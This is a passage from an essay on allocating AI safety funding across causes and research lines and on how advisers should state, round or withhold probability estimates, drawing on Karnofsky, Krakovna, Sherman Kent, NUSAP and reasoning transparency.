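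### Dividing money between worldviews

Charitable foundations face a harder version of this problem because they also choose between AI safety and very different causes. In 2016 Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, proposed worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a combination of moral and factual beliefs that favours certain kinds of giving. For example, someone who cares mostly about the distant future may fund work on AI risk, while someone who gives animals' suffering great weight may fund campaigns against factory farming.

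Karnofsky argued that a funder should not give everything to the worldview with the highest expected value. Each worldview's best opportunities are limited, so returns diminish as it gets more money. A foundation that works in several areas also learns about them and can change direction later. And if people with different worldviews had to agree on how to divide the money before they knew which worldview would control it, they would probably all want a guaranteed share.

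In 2018 Karnofsky wrote that worldviews focused on the long-term future would probably get at least half of Open Philanthropy's money. That share need not match the probability he gave those worldviews. A funder can put 20% on a moral view and still give it half her budget, because a great deal is at stake if it is right or because it has better projects to fund. Karnofsky's arguments support giving every plausible worldview a substantial share, but whether that means 10% or 30% is a matter of judgement.

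### What an average of ideal shares means

Some people have tried to set such shares by surveying a group. In 2019, the Centre for Effective Altruism asked people at its Leaders Forum roughly what percentage of the movement's resources each cause should get over the next five years. The organisers could then average the answers.

If five of ten leaders want 60% of the money to go to AI and the other five want 10%, the average is 35%, which none of them recommends. The group would also spend 35% on AI if each leader controlled a tenth of the money and divided it according to her own ideal.

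They probably wouldn't do that if they knew one another's plans. The first five want 60% for AI overall but control only half the money, so they would spend all their money on AI. The others would see that AI already had far more than the 10% they want and give it nothing, so AI would end up with 50%. The average of people's ideals therefore doesn't even predict what the same people would do with the money.

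If leaders expect the average to guide spending, they may also exaggerate their answers to move it. Suppose nine leaders give AI an average of 20% and the tenth thinks 30% is right. An honest answer brings the average to 21%. If she says 100%, it rises to 28%, closer to what she wants. The median is harder to manipulate this way, but medians may not add up to 100%. For example, if three people each want 80% for a different cause and 10% for each of the other two, every cause has a median of 10%, and the total is only 30%.

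As with surveys about the risk itself, the result also depends on who is asked. An average like this can fairly describe what a particular group wants. Anyone who uses it as a target has to argue that these people know more than others, and that averaging is a good way to combine what they know.

Interviews can show what people favour without asking them for percentages. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 experts in 2023 and 2024 which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. They were most excited about governance research and two technical directions, mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and black-box evaluations (testing how it behaves from outside). The number of mentions should not be converted into shares of a budget. The interviewer warns that the experts may not represent the field and that not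 every topic came up in every conversation. An expert may also name a direction because too few people work on it now, and change her answer once 50 more have joined.

### Scores that disagree with the shares

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk, has a page called "AI Risk Portfolio Analysis" that goes into much finer detail. It gives each kind of risk a priority score, and it gives shares of effort for different assumptions about how soon advanced AI will arrive. These are the scores, with the shares they would imply if effort were simply proportional to them:

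| Kind of risk | Priority score | Implied share |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1.28 | 28% |
| Misuse | 1.68 | 37% |
| Structural (such as harm to institutions) | 1.62 | 35% |

For medium timelines, however, the page gives misalignment 50–60%.

Diminishing returns can't explain the gap if they are the same for each risk. Misalignment has the lowest score, so any rule that gives larger shares to risks with higher scores would give it less than a third of the budget. If the scores were right and returns were logarithmic, giving misalignment 55% and dividing the rest equally would waste about 14% of the budget.

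The two sets of figures could still be compatible. The scores might cover all timelines while the 50–60% applies only to one, or misalignment research might need more money before it achieves anything. Perhaps other funders already cover the other two risks. Each explanation implies different shares when circumstances change, so a planner needs to know which one applies before using the table.

Giving the scores to two decimal places is a smaller problem. Misuse scores only 4% more than structural risk, so raising the structural score by 5% would reverse their order, and hardly anybody can judge the importance of such risks that finely. The range of 50–60% is much harder to justify than the score of 1.68, even though it looks more modest, because it doesn't include the share that the scores imply.

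### A portfolio without percentages

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2017) argues for spreading effort in a way that does not depend on any of these figures. She starts from researchers' disagreement about what future AI will be like. Some assume that it will resemble today's systems and run experiments on those. Others think it may be quite different and look for principles that would apply to any design. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify what AI should avoid or let it learn this from people, how abstractly to treat each problem, and whether a system built from separate parts would be safer than a unified one.

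She argues that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. Suppose there is a 60% chance that future AI resembles today's and a 40% chance that it doesn't. If two teams both assume that it does, there is a 40% chance that both are wrong. If each team takes a different assumption, one of them will start from the right one, though it may still fail. The same division would make sense if the chances were 70% and 30%, so the funder doesn't need to know them exactly.

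Krakovna gives the example of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial. She considers that work quite useful to the field because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. A funder who ranked projects individually by their chance of success might have rejected it.

The approach is better at finding gaps than at setting the size of each team. Even three possible positions on each of the four questions above would give 81 combinations, so a field with 20 teams would have to leave most of them out. As in robust decision making, someone still has to judge which possibilities are likely enough to include. For grants, Krakovna mentions a lottery among proposals that pass a quality check.

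## When to state, round or withhold a number

Krakovna could make her case for spreading research effort without giving a percentage. Advisers often have less freedom, because a minister asks how likely a catastrophe is, or a foundation's board asks how much each line of research should get. An adviser can state her figure, round it or withhold it, and each choice can mislead people.

### What happens to a published number

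When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor retell this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers and officials turn the numbers back into vague fears. But if Khan had said "a small risk", nobody would have noticed that she and the experts disagreed about how bad 15% is.

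A published number can also anchor later estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament will do this. If the tournament were repeated and participants were again rewarded for predicting one another's forecasts, they could start from the published medians. Their estimates might then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI, and outsiders might mistake the convergence for progress. This is a conjecture, but it fits what psychologists know about anchoring.

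People also drop the caveats when they repeat a number. Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) observe in *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* that researchers usually know how good their own measurements are, but other people presume that a number is good. Error bars don't solve this, because an estimate can have a narrow range in the wrong place, just as a marksman with a crooked sight can put all his shots close together and still miss the target.

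The office of Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, once had to produce tables showing how another country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons not yet built. The analysts printed a caution in red across the tables in case someone separated them from the warnings, a safeguard that isn't available for a number a guest mentions on a podcast.

### What vague words hide

In March 1951, American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. They had worked on the text together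 and believed they agreed, but one had been thinking of about 20%, another of 80%, and the rest of something in between.

No attack came, but neither outcome would have shown that the phrase was wrong. Someone could at least have scored a long series of stated odds against what happened.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to fix the meanings. They started with 11 phrases and soon gave up, because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. The second version had five:

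| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

This scale would work badly for AI risk. Khan's 15% falls in a gap between the ranges for two phrases, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is below the lowest range. An analyst who had to choose a phrase would probably use "almost certainly not" for both 0.1% and 10%, although a 1% threshold for buying safety tests lies between them.

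Kent's opponents, whom he called poets, thought that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers are poets too and won't notice careful wording. Kent conceded this and gave up the idea of printing the chart in every report. His worry about words is supported by a colleague's survey, described in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. In it, Wark found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions.

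People often defend vague wording by saying that precise probabilities would bias decision-makers. That may be true, but *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that researchers had rarely tested this claim.

### Reporting how good a number is

An adviser can reduce these problems by saying how good her number is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide an analyst's confidence in an estimate into three parts, which matter for different reasons:

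| Part of confidence | What the analyst reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in evidence | How far the estimate depends on evidence about this case, and how far on what she assumed beforehand | People may think it wrong to impose costs on others without solid evidence |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Which other estimates a sensible person could hold | A decision has less legitimacy if well-informed people dispute its basis |
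| Responsiveness to new information | How much she expects further study to move her estimate, given the time and money available | It may be better to wait |

In 2007, CIA analysts were almost certain that a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so the agency's director told President Bush that he had low confidence in the judgement. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so the analysts had time to learn more.

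President Obama had less reason to wait in 2011, when the CIA thought it had found Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, because the analysts had run out of useful ways to investigate and bin Laden might leave. Estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%. Obama ordered the raid, although the probability was lower than in Bush's case.

Obama complained that the spread of estimates confused him. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, reply that analysts can always condense a range of probabilities into one clearer figure. A single figure is convenient for calculating expected value, but it would not have prompted Obama to ask why one official said 95% and the CIA's deputy director said 60%. The deputy director explained that the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

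The three parts also seem to make sense to people outside universities. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals invented cases, such as a hostage rescue, and found that each part separately affected how the professionals judged the decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them. They don't assess responsiveness, which is how much a forecast would change with new information. That may depend on the kind of information. Months of argument hardly changed forecasters' minds, but experiments on new AI systems might. If an adviser expects her estimate to change a lot within two years, she has a reason to recommend cheap precautions now and put off the expensive ones, unless waiting is dangerous.

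Funtowicz and Ravetz designed a notation called NUSAP, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Costanza and colleagues demonstrate it on a forecast that the Earth would warm by 1.6 to 4.5 °C in 40 years:

3 °C ± 50% [0.5]

The figure in brackets is a grade from 0 to 1 for the number's origins, or pedigree. The theory, the data and the degree of expert acceptance each get a score from 0 to 4, and the grade is the sum of these scores divided by 12. The warming forecast got 2 for each because it used computer models and indirect measurements and because experts accepted it only moderately.

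Suppose someone grades Carlsmith's original 5% in this way. The data are educated guesses, which score 1, and experts belong to competing schools, which scores 2. A sympathetic grader might give the theory 3 because it proposes causes, for a grade of 6/12, or 0.5. A sceptic who regards it as mere assertion would give it 0, for a grade of 0.25. The sympathetic grade is the same as the warming forecast's, although Carlsmith had far worse data, because a high theory score makes up for a low data score. Reporting the three scores is therefore more informative than reporting their average.

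The scheme has a better rule for multiplication, which gives a product the lowest grade among its factors. If a modeller multiplies a carefully measured number of cyberattacks by a guess about how much AI will help the attackers, the result gets the guess's grade. Costanza and colleagues warn that the grade is only "a simple and suggestive index". Their warning matters because people can repeat a grade of 0.5 without its caveats as easily as any other number.

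Muehlhauser (2017), then at Open Philanthropy, proposed a less formal practice that he called reasoning transparency. He asks writers to begin with their main conclusions, identify the most important considerations, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. This can take little effort. In one report he wrote "Supposedly (I haven't checked)" before a claim about a sleep monitor. In another passage he guessed what some studies would cost and added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

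Muehlhauser also quotes Open Philanthropy's estimate of the chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years: "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". An adviser could describe the risk of catastrophe in the same form. If safety tests are worth buying when the risk is 1% or more, officials could then decide using only the high-robustness estimate. The weakness is that writers rate the robustness of their own estimates, and they can be open about their reasoning even when it is bad.

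These schemes suit different uses. A minister deciding whether to act or wait needs above all to know how much the estimate might change. NUSAP is more useful in a long table where some figures are measurements and others are guesses. Most essays need only a few clauses like Muehlhauser's.

### Reasons for withholding a number

Kent kept the plain word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. His clients seldom accepted this. They told the analysts that they needed a figure for planning and would have to ask people who knew far less if the analysts refused. Similarly, an official who can't get a P(doom) from her adviser will easily find one online, but that isn't a sufficient reason for the adviser to give one, because it would justify inventing any number. Kent's office sometimes supplied the figures but called them planning assumptions instead of estimates.

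An adviser can most easily decline to give a number when no decision depends on it. If a government has already decided to require safety tests, and would do so whether the risk was 2% or 40%, an estimate adds little and gives people something to argue about. But other people may face decisions she doesn't know about, and she may want a record of how her views change. She can therefore write the number down with the date and her reasons, and give it to people who tell her what they want it for.

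She might also withhold a number because the wording of the question can change it a lot, as it did when researchers surveyed the public on two answer scales. One reply is to ask the question both ways and compare the answers with the 1% decision threshold. If both are above it, the tests are worth buying either way. The public's two answers fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so officials shouldn't use either to decide about the tests.

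A third worry is that the audience will think somebody measured the number. The adviser can often prevent this by saying that it is a judgement, as in "most of us think the risk is above 1%, but this is a judgement and we have no data". If she expects a press office to turn this into a headline percentage, she has a better case for withholding the number. But readers who get only words will supply their own numbers, as Kent's colleagues did, and may treat those as the experts' view.

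Sometimes a ranking is enough, such as when a budget covers only one of two research projects that cost the same. If the better project costs three times as much, a funder also has to know whether it is at least three times as good. A ranking also doesn't show near ties, which matter when the lower-ranked project has a stronger team.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that gave no number. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hundreds of researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed it. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but admire its bluntness. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it, just as the members of Kent's board could all accept "serious possibility". But the board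 was trying to tell its readers the odds, while the signatories were recommending a priority.

Leaving out the number was reasonable for a statement meant to get attention, but the statement would be little help to a government choosing between cheap safety tests and more thorough ones. Since it gives no probability or date, no later event could show that the signatories had overestimated the danger.

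Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also decline to give a probability, but they give readers more to dispute. They separate extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence, and ask what would have to fail before each could happen. A critic can then argue, for example, that people would recover from a collapse even if every attempt to prevent it had failed. The paper also expresses the gap between AI's capabilities and people's ability to control them as a subtraction, while acknowledging that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Some readers may mistake the equation for a measurement, even though it contains no numbers.

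### Rewriting an allocation

Precise figures are fine when readers can see where the precision comes from. Muehlhauser cites David Roodman, who used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a solar storm like the one in 1859. Roodman raised his estimate from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade and gave a 95% interval of 0 to 11.6% for the higher figure. Likewise, if 37% of survey respondents chose interpretability, 37% is the right figure to report.

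A judgement about AI risk needs a coarser scale. Carlsmith's estimate changed with his mood, so a second digit would have been meaningless. For small probabilities, most people probably can't distinguish steps finer than about a factor of three (0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%). Rounding made skilled forecasters less accurate on short-term political questions, so an adviser should use her unrounded figures in calculations and round only the result.

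Now suppose a foundation's staff recommend the following split of research money:

> 37% interpretability, 28% evaluations, 35% governance.

Readers can't tell whether this describes one foundation's grants or the whole field's spending, or what would count as a reason to change it. The staff could write this instead:

> Interpretability, evaluations and governance should each get about a third of what all funders together spend on the three over the next two years, though any share between a quarter and a half is defensible. We assume that each doubling of the money for a line of work adds about the same benefit. Four of us separately judged how much good a doubling would do on each line, and our weights for each fell between 25% and 50%. Our grants committee should give to whichever line is furthest below a third of the total. If interpretability tools miss most of the faults that testers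 plant in AI models next year, we will halve interpretability's weight, making the split about 20/40/40.

The staff lose very little by rounding to equal thirds. Even if 37/28/35 were exactly the right split, equal thirds would waste only 0.7% of the money under their assumption about returns. If the right weights could be anywhere between 25% and 50%, equal thirds would waste at most about 6%.

The assumption about returns matters more than the exact figures. The largest waste would be 11% with square-root returns and a third with constant returns. A critic who thinks that returns hardly diminish can now challenge the assumption, and the staff would have to answer. In the original version, she could dispute only the percentages.

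The instruction to the committee also prevents a likely mistake. Someone who read only "37% interpretability" might have spent 37% of the foundation's own budget on it, even if other funders were already giving interpretability more than its share.

The new version is much longer, and journalists will probably shorten it to "a third each". The staff can plan for that by starting with the figure that would do the least harm if someone repeated it alone.
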